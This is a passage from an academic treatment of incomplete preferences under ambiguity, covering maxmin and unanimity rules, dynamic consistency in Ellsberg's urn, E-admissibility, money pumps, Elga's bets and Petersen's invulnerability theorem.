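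These conditions are not enough if the person holds a new vote on each pair. When the vote is only between f and g⁺, one order favours each act, so the vote ties. The vote between f and g also ties. A person who always breaks ties by a fixed list, with g first, f second and g⁺ third, swaps g⁺ for f and then f for g, and so ends up worse off, although nothing is random and the voting rule never changes. Scoring all the acts together at the start and keeping those scores prevents this loss.

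The scores then depend on which acts are on the list. Suppose the list also contains f⁻ = (3.9, 0.9, 0.9) and (3.8, 0.8, 0.8), two inferior copies of f. Both are incomparable with g⁺ and g, so there are ten possible orders of the five acts. With four points for first place down to none for last, summed over the ten orders, f receives 35 points and g⁺ 30. Adding the two inferior acts moves f ahead of g⁺ without any new evidence about either. Minimax regret also depends on the list in this way when it compares more than two acts at once.

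Kaivanto also argues that the vote gives better than even odds of picking the option that turns out to be better. The argument is based on a puzzle in which someone sees one of two hidden numbers, chosen at random, and must guess whether it is the larger. Thomas Cover's solution is to draw a random threshold and guess "larger" if the visible number exceeds it. The guess is always right if the threshold falls between the two numbers and right half the time otherwise, so the overall chance of being right exceeds one half. Kaivanto treats g as the threshold between f and g⁺. In the one order where g falls between them, g⁺ turns out better than f, and the other two orders cancel out.

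The step from the puzzle to the choice is weak. In the puzzle, the odds are even outside the favourable case because a coin toss decides which number the person sees, but no coin toss decides whether f or g⁺ is better. The two other orders cancel only if they are equally likely, and Kaivanto says that the person has too little information to weight the orders. Counting each order once still gives them equal weights. If p1 is the right prior, f is better than g⁺ by 1.3, however many orders favour g⁺.

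The method gives f, g and h the same score, because the priors leave all six strict orders open and each act comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two.

A natural repair is to weight each order by the share of C's area covered by the priors that support it. The act f beats g only under priors that give the first state a probability above one third, and these cover four ninths of the triangle. So g beats f by five ninths to four ninths. By the same margin, f beats h and h beats g, so voting on pairs again produces a majority cycle. The Borda scores still tie.

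## Completed rankings when new information arrives

People often learn something between making a plan and carrying it out. A completed ranking that looks reasonable at one moment may rank a plan above its alternatives at first, but rank dropping it higher once the new information arrives.

Someone with a single prior updates by Bayes' rule. On learning that an event E occurred, the person divides the old probability of each state in E by the old probability of E, and gives every other state zero. *Prior-by-prior updating* applies this rule separately to every prior in the set. If a person with the prior set C learns that the third state has not occurred, p1 becomes (8/9, 1/9, 0), p2 becomes (1/9, 8/9, 0) and p3 becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the probability of the first state now runs from 1/9 to 8/9.

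A ranking is *dynamically consistent* if a plan that was best at the start stays best as information comes in. More precisely, if two acts a and b give the same outcomes everywhere outside an event E, the person must rank them the same way before and after learning that E occurred.

The unanimity rule meets this standard. For any such a and b, and any prior p that gives E a positive probability,

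Eₚ(a) − Eₚ(b) = p(E) × (the difference between their expected utilities after updating p on E).

Under each prior, the act with the higher expected utility is therefore the same before and after the news, so news does not change whether all the priors give the same ranking. The some-prior rule, majority voting and expected utility under a single prior are dynamically consistent for the same reason. The maxmin rule is not, because it evaluates each act under the prior that is worst for that act, and news can change which prior that is.

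### A reversal in Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow. Suppose a person must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the marble drawn is red or yellow and one that pays 1 if it is blue or yellow. Before the bet pays out, the person will learn whether the marble is yellow and may then switch bets. If it is yellow, both bets pay; otherwise, the choice is between red and blue.

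| Bet | Probability of winning before the news | After learning "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 0 to 2/3 |

Suppose one-third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The maxmin rule ranks bets with the same prize by their lowest probability of winning, so it ranks "blue or yellow" (2/3) above "red or yellow" (1/3). If the person then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow and updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, so the ranking reverses. If they learn that the ball is yellow, both bets win and they are indifferent. The person therefore starts by choosing "blue or yellow", even though they will not prefer it once they learn whether the ball is yellow.

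Blue and yellow marbles total sixty however they are split, so a bet on both colors has a known chance of winning. Once yellow is ruled out, the bet can win only on blue, and its worst case is an urn with no blue marbles. That possibility did not matter before, because all sixty marbles would then have been yellow.

The unanimity rule ranks neither bet above the other, before or after the news, because at both times the bet on red does better if the urn holds fewer than thirty blue marbles and the bet on blue does better if it holds more. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the completion.

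The reversal occurs even when an urn with no blue marbles is ruled out. In a 2021 presentation of their work, Bastianello and colleagues limit the number of blue marbles to between 15 and 45. The maxmin rule then ranks "blue or yellow" higher at first, by 2/3 to 1/2, but ranks red higher after the news, by 2/5 to 1/3.

### Updating the firm judgements first

One response is to accept the reversal. Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, ask what a person's firm judgements before the news, which follow the unanimity rule, imply for the choices the person must make afterwards. They propose two conditions that extend the consistency and default-to-certainty conditions to the arrival of news.

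- If a and b differ only within E, and a is provably at least as good as b before the news, the person ranks a at least as high as b after learning E.
- Take an act f and a constant act x, and consider the act that gives f's outcomes within E and x elsewhere. If it is not provably at least as good as x before the news, the person strictly prefers x to f after learning E.

Suppose the news is that the third state has not occurred. To value f = (4, 1, 1) after this news, the person compares (4, 1, x) with a sure x. The expected utility of (4, 1, x) is at least x under every prior in C exactly when x is at most 4/3, so f is worth 4/3, its lowest expected utility over the updated set.

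Faro and Lefort prove that this holds in general. Suppose that the firm judgements satisfy the axioms of the unanimity rule, and that choices after the news are complete, transitive and continuous and do not treat all acts as equally good. Then the two conditions hold exactly when the person updates the set prior by prior and chooses by the maxmin rule over the updated set. Cesaltina Pires had already derived prior-by-prior updating by assuming that choices after the news satisfy the axioms of the maxmin rule, whereas Faro and Lefort derive this. If the news carries no information, their result reduces to the maxmin theorem of Gilboa and colleagues.

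The theorem does not tie choices before the news to choices after it. For example, the act j = (1.4, 1.4, 1) matches f in the third state. Before the news, f is worth 1.3 and j is worth 1.08, its value under p3, so the person plans to choose f. After the person learns that the third state has not occurred, f is worth 1.33 and j is worth 1.4, so the person prefers j.

Faro and Lefort argue that a person of this kind need not be dynamically consistent, because the person's preferences are inherently incomplete and the maxmin rule is used only when a choice has to be made. Dynamic consistency is compelling where hard evidence supports the ranking, and the unanimity rule provides it there. This argument fits f and j, which the priors in C leave unranked at both times. However, the person can foresee the change of mind and still has to decide what to do about it.

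### Enlarging the prior set

Another response is to change the prior set so that the maxmin rule no longer produces reversals. Epstein and Schneider (2003) show that a person who follows the maxmin rule at every time and after every possible piece of news is dynamically consistent exactly when the prior set is *rectangular* and the person updates it prior by prior. They present this as the counterpart of the result for a single prior, where dynamic consistency requires Bayes' rule.

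A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every distribution that can be built from its members in the following way. One prior gives the probabilities of the possible pieces of news. For each piece of news, another prior, updated on that news, gives the probabilities of the states that remain.

The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the news is whether the marble is yellow. An expert who thinks all sixty non-red marbles are yellow gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3. An expert who thinks all sixty are blue gives red a probability of 1/3 if the marble is not yellow. Multiplying these probabilities gives red a probability of 1/9, but every expert gives it 1/3 because thirty of the ninety marbles are red. The set is rectangular when the news is whether the marble is red, because every prior gives red the same probability.

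Bastianello and colleagues show how to repair a set that fails. They look for a revised unanimity rule that adds no ranking the original experts did not share. The revised rule must keep the original rule's comparisons of sure amounts with bets on what the news will be, and every ranking the experts would share once the news is in. Among the rules that meet these conditions, they choose the one that ranks the fewest pairs. They prove that this rule uses the original set plus all the combinations described above. Completing this rule with default to certainty gives a maxmin rule that is dynamically consistent for that news.

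The enlarged set removes both reversals. In the urn, "red or yellow" is worth 1/3 and "blue or yellow" is worth 0 before the news, so the person already prefers "red or yellow". In the running example, the enlarged set contains a prior of about (0.02, 0.18, 0.8), which combines p3's probability for the third state with p2's relative probabilities for the other two. This prior lowers the value of f to 1.07, just below j's 1.08.

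Enlarging the set of priors has a serious drawback, because it can reverse a preference that every original prior supports, even between bets with known odds. Every original prior for the urn gives red a probability of 1/3 and "blue or yellow" a probability of 2/3, so the unanimity rule prefers a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on red. In the enlarged set, the probability of red runs from 1/9 to 1, so the maxmin rule values the bet on red at 1/9 and the bet on "blue or yellow" at 0, and prefers red.

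Bastianello and colleagues, who devised this example, accept it and read the change as a sign that the coming news makes the situation more ambiguous. They contrast their view with that of Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, who would require dynamic consistency only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect. On that view, a person may prefer "blue or yellow" now and red after hearing "not yellow".

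The enlarged set also depends on which news the person expects. If the person will learn whether the first state has occurred, f keeps its value of 1.3. If the person will instead learn whether the second state has occurred, or whether the third has, f falls to 1.07, and a sure 1.2 beats it although f is better under every prior in C. This variation is acceptable if the set only summarises preferences, but not if it records evidence, because a timetable of future announcements is no evidence about the urn or the states.

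### Weighing the best and worst cases after the news

Under the alpha-maxmin rule, choices alone do not determine how prior-by-prior updating changes a ranking, because the same choices can fit several combinations of prior set and weight. Frick and colleagues give two such combinations that lead to different rankings after the same news.

| | Weight on worst case | Priors on the line between | Bet on state 1, before | After learning "not state 3" |
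|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 1 | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Second description | 3/4 | (5/6, 1/12, 1/12) and (1/6, 5/12, 5/12) | 1/3 | 0.44 |

Before the news, the two descriptions imply the same preferences over all acts. Afterwards, the first implies preferring the bet to a sure 0.47, and the second implies the reverse. So no axiom on choices alone can justify updating each prior in the set.

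The firm rankings solve the problem because they determine the set of priors. Frick and colleagues extend security-potential dominance to the arrival of news. Their condition applies when, by the firm rankings before the news, one act is at least as secure as another within E and has at least as much potential there. The person must then rank the first act at least as high as the second after learning E. Given constant independence, the condition holds exactly when the person applies the alpha-maxmin rule to the set of priors updated prior by prior.

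The theorem allows the weight on the lowest value to change when information arrives. After the person learns that the third state has not occurred, the value of f ranges from 1.33 to 3.67. At a weight of 0.5, f is worth 2.5 and ranks above g, which is worth 2. If the news makes the person more cautious and the weight rises to 0.8, f is worth 1.8 and ranks below g. Frick and colleagues see this flexibility as useful because surprising news may affect people differently from expected news. They also give an extra condition that keeps the weight constant.

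Rectangular sets do not guarantee dynamic consistency here, as Frick and colleagues note from work by Patrick Beissner and others. Take the enlarged set for Ellsberg's urn, and suppose a person who weights the best and worst cases equally compares "red or yellow" with an act that pays 1 on yellow and 0.6 otherwise. Before the news, the first is worth 0.67 and the second 0.73. After "not yellow", the first becomes a bet on red and is still worth 0.67, but the second pays only 0.6, so the ranking reverses. The second act's best case before the news relied on a high probability of yellow, which the news has ruled out.

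### Whether the reversals are irrational

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think such results discredit the whole approach. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), first circulated as *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they argue that Ellsberg's choices cannot be rational if their consequences over time are absurd. They count a choice as rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of it.

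Their argument does not depend on the maxmin rule. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers red to blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Once the person learns that the marble is not yellow, both choices are between red and blue. If the person considers only what can still happen, they must reverse one of the earlier choices, whatever updating rule they use.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's reasoning but not their conclusion. No theory of complete rankings can fully combine three desirable properties: allowing any attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, the requirement that choices depend only on what can still happen. Siniscalchi holds that giving up any one of them is coherent. The unanimity rule avoids the conflict by giving up completeness. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude Bewley's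 approach from their critique, which is aimed at the completed rankings.

Both sides, including Siniscalchi, agree that a person who does not foresee the reversal can act irrationally. Suppose this person can take the bet on "red or yellow" outright, or pay 0.01 to choose between red and blue after hearing whether the marble is yellow, with yellow paying 1 either way. The person plans to choose blue, so values the second option at 2/3 less the fee and pays. On hearing "not yellow", the person chooses red, and has in effect paid 0.01 more than necessary for the bet on "red or yellow".

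They disagree about a person who does foresee it. Such a person would rather commit to "blue or yellow" now, with a worst-case chance of winning of 2/3, than hear the news first and end up with red, with a worst-case chance of 1/3. The person would give up almost a third of the prize to avoid the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this person to a statistician who refuses to look at free data.

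Siniscalchi replies that the two options differ in more than information. Hearing the news first also means losing the power to commit, so the person faces a tradeoff between the two. Someone who could commit to any plan would never be worse off for the news, because they could plan to ignore it. In a variant of the example, the person must bet either on "red or yellow" or on blue alone. Without news, the better bet is "red or yellow", which has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3. A person who could hear the news and commit to choosing blue unless the marble is yellow would in effect be betting on "blue or yellow", which raises the worst case to 2/3. The information is therefore valuable, but a person who cannot commit will switch to red on hearing that the marble is not yellow, which returns the worst case to 1/3.

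Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes because the craving is physical and reasoning can't remove it, whereas a way of handling ambiguity is a mental construct that a person can revise. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study only the preferences that remain after a person has had every chance to reconsider, and that if the inconsistency survives reflection, calling it embarrassing expresses the critic's taste. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) supports this with a theorem that derives foresighted planning from assumptions about preferences over whole decision trees.

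A person can also avoid the reversal by sticking to the original plan and updating beliefs to fit it, as Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that sunk costs then affect choices. Suppose a bet on red or blue pays 1 if that color is drawn, and for a fee the person can make it pay 1 on yellow too. If the fee is 0.3, the person pays it and plans to choose blue, for a worst-case expected payoff of 0.37 after the fee. If the fee is 0.35, the person declines it and plans to choose red, for a worst case of 0.33. After hearing "not yellow", the person faces the same choice with the same information in both cases, yet bets on blue in the first and red in the second. To justify blue, the person has to discard the priors that give blue a probability below 1/6.

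Siniscalchi thinks the sunk cost is a distraction, since the fee only determines which plan is best at the start, but shares the underlying worry and offers a clearer example. Suppose the urn holds thirty red marbles and at most thirty blue ones, and the person will bet on red or blue after hearing that the marble is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on red, and the person updates every prior. If yellow pays 1, betting on blue is a best plan, and sticking to it means keeping only the prior that gives each colour one third. The person has the same information in both cases but faces ambiguity only when yellow pays nothing. Ellsberg and most later writers take ambiguity to depend on information, so Siniscalchi thinks dynamic consistency does not justify this result.

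In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a gap in the standard theory, which does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Nehring, commenting in the same journal issue, suggests that a rational response to ambiguity depends on the context and may violate the usual consistency conditions on choice. Ambiguity aversion then appears as a "semi-rational" response when one imposes those conditions anyway.

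Someone completing an incomplete ranking can separate these cases by checking whether each choice violates a firm judgement. Paying 0.01 more than necessary for "red or yellow" violates one, because the same bet without the fee is better under every prior. Committing early to "blue or yellow" violates none, because that bet is better than "red or yellow" under some priors and worse under others. Sticking to blue after the news also violates none, but someone who defends that choice by discarding priors is claiming to know more about the urn than the evidence supports.

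## Choosing without completing the ranking

Every completion adds something that the priors do not settle, such as a weight on the worst case or a favoured prior. On a rival view, people can choose without this addition. Someone choosing among f, g and h has to identify the acceptable options and take one, and neither step requires a complete ranking. Defenders of this view need a sensible rule for deciding which options on a menu are acceptable, and a reply to the objection that people who choose this way can needlessly lose value.

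### Two rules for a menu

The philosopher Isaac Levi formulated *E-admissibility*, which accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility on the menu under at least one prior. The statistician Peter Walley worked with *maximality*, which accepts an option unless some single rival has a higher expected utility under every prior. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives formulas for both:

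- E-admissibility: a is acceptable if and only if there is a prior p in C such that Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b) for every option b.
- Maximality: a is acceptable if and only if for every option b there is a prior p in C such that Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b).

An option is E-admissible if a single prior in C makes it at least as good as every other option on the menu. Maximality is weaker because the prior can differ from rival to rival, so every E-admissible option is also maximal. On a menu of two, both rules accept the same options as the some-prior rule. Both also accept f, g and h, since each is best at one corner of C.

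Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show how the rules differ using two opposite bets and a sure payoff of 0.4 (*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*). The table uses the same options and lets the probability of the first state be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Option | Value if the chance is 0.1 | If 0.5 | If 0.9 | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
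| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| Sure 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no | yes |

Whatever the chance, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure 0.4 is never best. But neither bet beats the sure 0.4 under every prior, since (1, 0) is worth less when the chance is below 0.4 and (0, 1) is worth less when it is above 0.6.

De Bock's framework can represent a person who believes that at least one of several options is better than the status quo without knowing which one. Someone holding the sure 0.4 is in that position. Under E-admissibility, knowing that a better option exists is enough to reject the sure amount. A defender of maximality can answer that the person still doesn't know which bet to take, and that the wrong one may be worth only 0.1.

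Randomizing strengthens the case for E-admissibility. If a fair coin decides between the two bets, the person has an even chance of winning in either state, which is worth 0.5 and beats the sure 0.4 under every prior. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses an argument of this kind to doubt that options like the sure 0.4 are optimal. No mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every prior, because under the prior that makes that option best, the mixture's value is an average of values no higher than the option's.

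The two rules coincide when the menu contains every mixture of its options and the prior set includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues show why the second condition matters, using a prior set that lacks part of its boundary. In their example, one act is not best under any prior in the set, yet no mixture of the other acts beats it under all of them. Restoring the single prior (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) makes the act E-admissible.

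Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, gives a reason to doubt choosing by coin toss. A consumer cannot decide whether to trade two oranges for four apples, or whether to trade two apples for four oranges. Tossing a coin between the trades brings one extra apple and one extra orange on average, and the consumer would gladly have one more of each. Yet the toss leads to only one of the trades, and the consumer prefers neither to keeping their fruit. Lederman's axiom of *Negative Dominance* forbids preferring one gamble to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lederman proves that, if enough outcomes are incomparable, the axiom conflicts with independence.

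Strictly, the axiom does not rule out preferring the coin toss to the sure 0.4, because the bets eventually pay 1 or 0 and the person can rank both amounts against 0.4. But the reasoning behind the axiom still applies, since the coin will leave the person holding a bet that they did not prefer to the sure amount. Someone who acts on that reasoning has to give up independence, which the unanimity rule otherwise satisfies.

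Troffaes compares more decision rules using a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The six options, written as (utility if heads, utility if tails), are (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 2), (0.5, 3), (4.1, −0.3) and (2.35, 2.35).

| Rule | Accepted options |
|---|---|
| Best case | (0, 4) |
| E-admissibility | (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 2) |
| Maximality | (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 2), sure 2.35 |
| Twofold preferences | (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 2), sure 2.35, (4.1, −0.3) |
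| Maxmin rule | sure 2.35 |

The maxmin rule picks the sure 2.35, which is best under no prior. Troffaes proves that the rule's choice is always maximal, but it need not be E-admissible. Taking (0, 4) with probability 0.2 and (3, 2) with probability 0.8 has an expected value of 2.4 in both states, so a cautious person who can randomise will reject the sure 2.35 too. When evidence narrows the range of priors, E-admissibility and maximality never accept more options and often accept fewer, whereas the maxmin rule usually picks a single option even when the person knows nothing.

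### What one more option does

If the menu contains only (1, 0) and the sure 0.4, the sure amount is E-admissible because it is best whenever the chance of the first state is below 0.4. It is no longer E-admissible once (0, 1) is added, although neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) beats it under every prior. E-admissibility therefore cannot be determined by comparing options two at a time. Under maximality, an added option can remove only the options that it beats under every prior.

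The same thing can happen to f if the act (6.2, 0, 0) is added to f, g and h. For f to do at least as well as g, the first state needs a probability of at least 1/3. For f to do at least as well as the new act, that probability must be at most 0.3125. No prior meets both conditions, so f is no longer E-admissible, though it remains maximal because it beats g under p1 and the new act under p2. Minimax regret, by contrast, selects only f from this menu.

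E-admissibility is the better rule here. Taking the new act with probability 0.49 and g otherwise gives (4.058, 1.02, 1.02), which is better than f in every state, so the new act is relevant to whether f should be chosen.

Under either rule, adding an option to the menu can make others unacceptable but cannot make an unacceptable one acceptable. If an option is best under some prior on the longer menu, it is also best under that prior on the shorter one. Likewise, for maximality, if no rival on the longer menu beats an option under every prior, no rival on the shorter menu does.

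### Taking one of the acceptable options

A person who finds f, g and h all acceptable still has to choose one. Levi adds further tests after E-admissibility, such as security. Someone who applies the worst-case test only to the acceptable options chooses g, as they would under the maxmin rule. In the example with two bets, however, this person never considers the sure 0.4, because E-admissibility has already excluded it.

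Under Bewley's *inertia* rule, a person keeps their current plan unless every prior favours a change. Someone who holds g keeps it when offered f or h, and someone who holds f gives it up for a constant act only if that act is worth more than 3.4. Two people with the same priors and utilities can therefore hold different acts indefinitely if they started with different ones. Economists have used inertia to explain attachment to the status quo, and Lederman credits such an explanation to Michael Mandler. The rule doesn't apply when someone faces a new menu with no default.

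The value of deferring a choice when the ranking has a gap depends on whether the person will learn more by waiting. Suppose waiting lowers utility by 0.1 and reveals the state. The person will then take f in the first state, g in the second and h in the third, which gives utilities of (3.9, 1.9, 2.9). The expected utilities under p1, p2 and p3 are 3.6, 2.2 and 2.9, so waiting beats f, g and h under every prior, and the unanimity rule already recommends it. If waiting reveals nothing, then waiting before taking f, g or h is worse by 0.1 in every state than taking the same act now. Deferral is therefore either already supported by the firm judgements or wasteful, at least when waiting lowers utility.

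Randomising helps when the acceptable options hedge one another, as the two bets do. Otherwise it only determines which option the person gets. A coin toss between f and h gives (3.5, 0.5, 2), which is still incomparable with g. *Randomization vs. selection* (Danan, 2010) examines whether someone without a preference should toss a coin or simply pick.

Coins also raise a problem for people who reason state by state. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two incomparable prizes goes in which of two boxes, and someone then adds a small bonus to the left box. However the coin landed, the left box holds one prize plus the bonus and the right box holds the other prize, so the contents may still be incomparable. A principle called Statewise Maximality therefore permits taking either box. Another, Stochastic Dominance, requires taking the left box, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes,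 plus the bonus. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the second principle. If the prizes are f and g, the unanimity rule also requires the left box. Before anyone opens the boxes, each is equally likely to hold f or g, so the bonus makes the left one better under every prior.

### A permitted loss of 0.1

The best-known argument for completing a ranking is that the *money pump* discredits incomplete preferences. A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave a person worse off, such as swapping g⁺ for f and then f for g. The argument has four premises.

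- *Permission*: if neither of two acts is better than the other, the person may take either.
- *No memory*: what the person may take depends only on the options still open.
- *Accumulation*: if each step in a series is permissible, so is the whole series.
- *No sure loss*: a rational person may not end up with an act that is worse, under every prior, than one they could have kept.

Permission and No memory imply that each swap is allowed. Accumulation implies that making both is allowed, and No sure loss implies that it is not. A person who accepts all four premises therefore cannot have incomparable acts with this structure. A complete and transitive ranking avoids the problem, because anyone who ranks f at least as high as g⁺ must then rank f above g.

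The argument shows less than the pump against majority voting, where the person strictly preferred each swap and lost 1.5. Here the person may make the swaps that lead to a loss but is never required to. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that, under E-admissibility, maximality and the maxmin rule, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a sure loss. A bet is favourable if it is the only acceptable choice when the alternative is not betting. If a collection did add up to a sure loss, its total would have negative expected utility under every prior in the set. Under any one of those priors, at least one of the bets would then have negative expected utility, so that bet could not be favourable.

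Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only *Suzumura consistency*, not completeness or transitivity. Under this condition, a chain of "at least as good as" judgements never leads from one act to another that is strictly better than the first. The unanimity rule satisfies the condition because it is transitive, but the some-prior rule violates it because of its cycle among g⁺, g and f.

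Defenders of incomplete preferences can reject Permission or No memory. Inertia violates Permission because it stops the holder of g⁺ from taking f. That blocks this pump, but inertia leads to a bad result in a case where the status quo is to do nothing.

### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes two bets on a claim H, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The person offered the bets knows in advance about both, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

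Someone with a single prior accepts A if the probability of H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, and so always accepts at least one. Elga's main premise is that every perfectly rational person would accept at least one. Elga lets the probability of H range from 0.1 to 0.8, the same range that C gives the first state. A alone is then worth between −5 and 12.5, and B alone between −7.5 and 10. If a person with this range of probabilities may refuse each bet considered separately, they may refuse both and end up with 0 instead of a certain 5. A person who applies inertia to one bet at a time will refuse both, because the status quo is not to bet.

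Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and thought that forbidding this would make judgements of probability too rigid over time. Elga finds this absurd. He looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves B optional when it is the only one offered, and finds none of the candidates satisfactory.

| Proposal | How it avoids refusing both | Elga's objection |
|---|---|---|
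| Bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 0.45 | The person accepts both bets | Evidence too vague to fix a probability should not fix an exact price, such as 45 for a ticket that pays 100 if H is true |
| Narrow the range after each choice | Refusing A narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the person accepts B | The person has no new evidence; by this rule, putting on a rain poncho would make someone confident of rain |
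| Make a plan and keep to it | Refusing A commits the person to accepting B | Refusing B has the same consequences as it has for someone who never had the chance to take A |
| Judge whole sequences | Each refusal is permissible but the pair is not | The same as for planning |

The midpoint rule is the alpha-maxmin rule with a weight of one half, so it is a completion. Elga's objection to it applies to every completion that assigns exact prices. If the argument works, it counts against completing a prior set as well as against leaving the ranking incomplete, and the person should have had a single prior from the start.

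Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* denies that Elga has established the main premise. The premise does not follow from the principle that nobody should choose an option when another is better whatever happens, because the person chooses about A and later about B, and never between accepting both bets and refusing both. Elga admits to having no further argument for the premise beyond asking readers to imagine the case vividly.

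Chandler also points out that the value of A depends on what the person expects to do about B. Someone who follows the maxmin rule with the range 0.1 to 0.8 would accept B after accepting A, because the two bets together give a sure 5, while A alone has a worst-case expected value of −5. After refusing A, they would also refuse B, whose worst-case expected value is −7.5. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the person accepts both bets. Chandler proves that the maxmin rule always leads to at least one acceptance, provided the person can predict their own later choices and beliefs.

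E-admissibility and maximality do not have this property. The person knows that they will be permitted either to accept or to refuse B, so they may be unsure which they will do. Suppose they expect to accept B with probability one half whatever they do about A. If the probability of H is 0.8, accepting A has an expected value of 5 if they then accept B and −5 if they refuse it, which averages 0. Refusing A has an expected value of 10 if they then accept B and 0 if they refuse it, which averages 5. The person may therefore refuse A. They may later refuse B too, because the prior that gives H a probability of 0.1 permits it. Completing the ranking by caution does better here than leaving it incomplete, although it did worse when news arrived in Ellsberg's urn.

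Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The most important assumption is No memory, which supports Elga's objections to planning and to judging sequences. Elga compares a rule against breaking plans to a rule against breaking mirrors, arguing that someone who doesn't mind breaking them has no reason not to. The comparison seems unfair to me. Accepting both bets above ranks higher than refusing both on every prior in the set, so the plan protects a firm judgement. Following the plan also sacrifices nothing by the person's own standards, since accepting B is permissible anyway.

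Elga still has a point. Once the person has refused A, accepting B can no longer secure the 5, and the remaining options give no reason to accept it. Any reason to accept B must come from the policy the person adopted beforehand.

### Remembering what one gave up

One such policy is never to take an act worse than one already passed up. Defenders of incomplete preferences trace it to Mandler's work in 2005. Someone who has swapped g⁺ for f may keep f, but may not then swap f for g. In Elga's case the policy has to cover plans as well as single acts. A person who refuses A has passed up the plan of accepting both bets, which is worth 5, so they may not also refuse B and end with 0.

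Alternatively, the person can plan ahead, choose any plan unless another is better under every prior, and carry it out. In Elga's case there are three such plans: accept both, accept only A, or accept only B. In the money pump, the plan that ends with g is ruled out from the start, because keeping g⁺ is better under every prior. Both policies only narrow the choices that the priors leave open, so neither requires the person to take an act they consider worse than another on offer.

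This narrowing may mean that the person is implicitly completing the ranking. Before the first swap, someone holding f could exchange it for any constant act worth more than 1.3. After giving up g⁺ to get f, they must refuse any constant act worth less than 2.1, as if f were worth at least that much.

The effect can spread to other acts. Suppose a person chooses f over a sure 3, knowing that someone will then offer three tickets, each paying 1 in the first state and costing 0.6. Refusing the tickets would leave them with (4, 1, 1), which is worse in every state than the (4.2, 1.2, 1.2) they would have had from the sure 3 and the tickets. So they must buy the tickets. The same holds at any price below 2/3, which is the lowest probability of the first state at which f is worth 3. The person has to bet on these tickets as if they had ruled out the lower probabilities, although their beliefs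 have not changed.

This follows from the result that maximality and E-admissibility coincide when the menu includes every mixture, applied here to whole plans. If no plan, and no random mixture of plans, beats a given plan under every prior, then some prior in C makes that plan best. Someone who foresees all their choices and follows such a plan therefore behaves as a person with that single prior might, so an observer could not tell from those choices that their preferences are incomplete.

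The set of plans the person would have accepted remains incomplete. A person with the prior p1 must reject the plan of accepting only bet A, while a person with the prior set C may choose it. This difference matters for a theory of what the person is entitled to do, but much less for predicting what they will do once the plan is under way. The equivalence also fails for people who cannot randomise or who meet options they did not foresee.

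### Petersen's theorem and agents that accept shutdown

Sami Petersen proved a formal version of the claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it could avoid doing so. The proof uses *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, a rule based on Bradley's Strong Maximality. Bradley's rule rejects any option worse than another, then any option exactly as good as one already rejected. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may follow a plan at each point only if the plan passes Bradley's test among those still available and no earlier alternative was better.

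Petersen shows that a plan acceptable at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that a plan unacceptable at the start never becomes acceptable. This holds when the agent knows what each choice leads to, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen drops this condition for agents that reason backwards from their last choice. Under the rule, the agent in the money pump can keep g⁺ or end with f, but cannot end with g.

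The proofs assume that the agent has a single probability distribution and that the gaps in its ranking come from its tastes. The core of the argument should also hold for several priors, because the unanimity rule is dynamically consistent.

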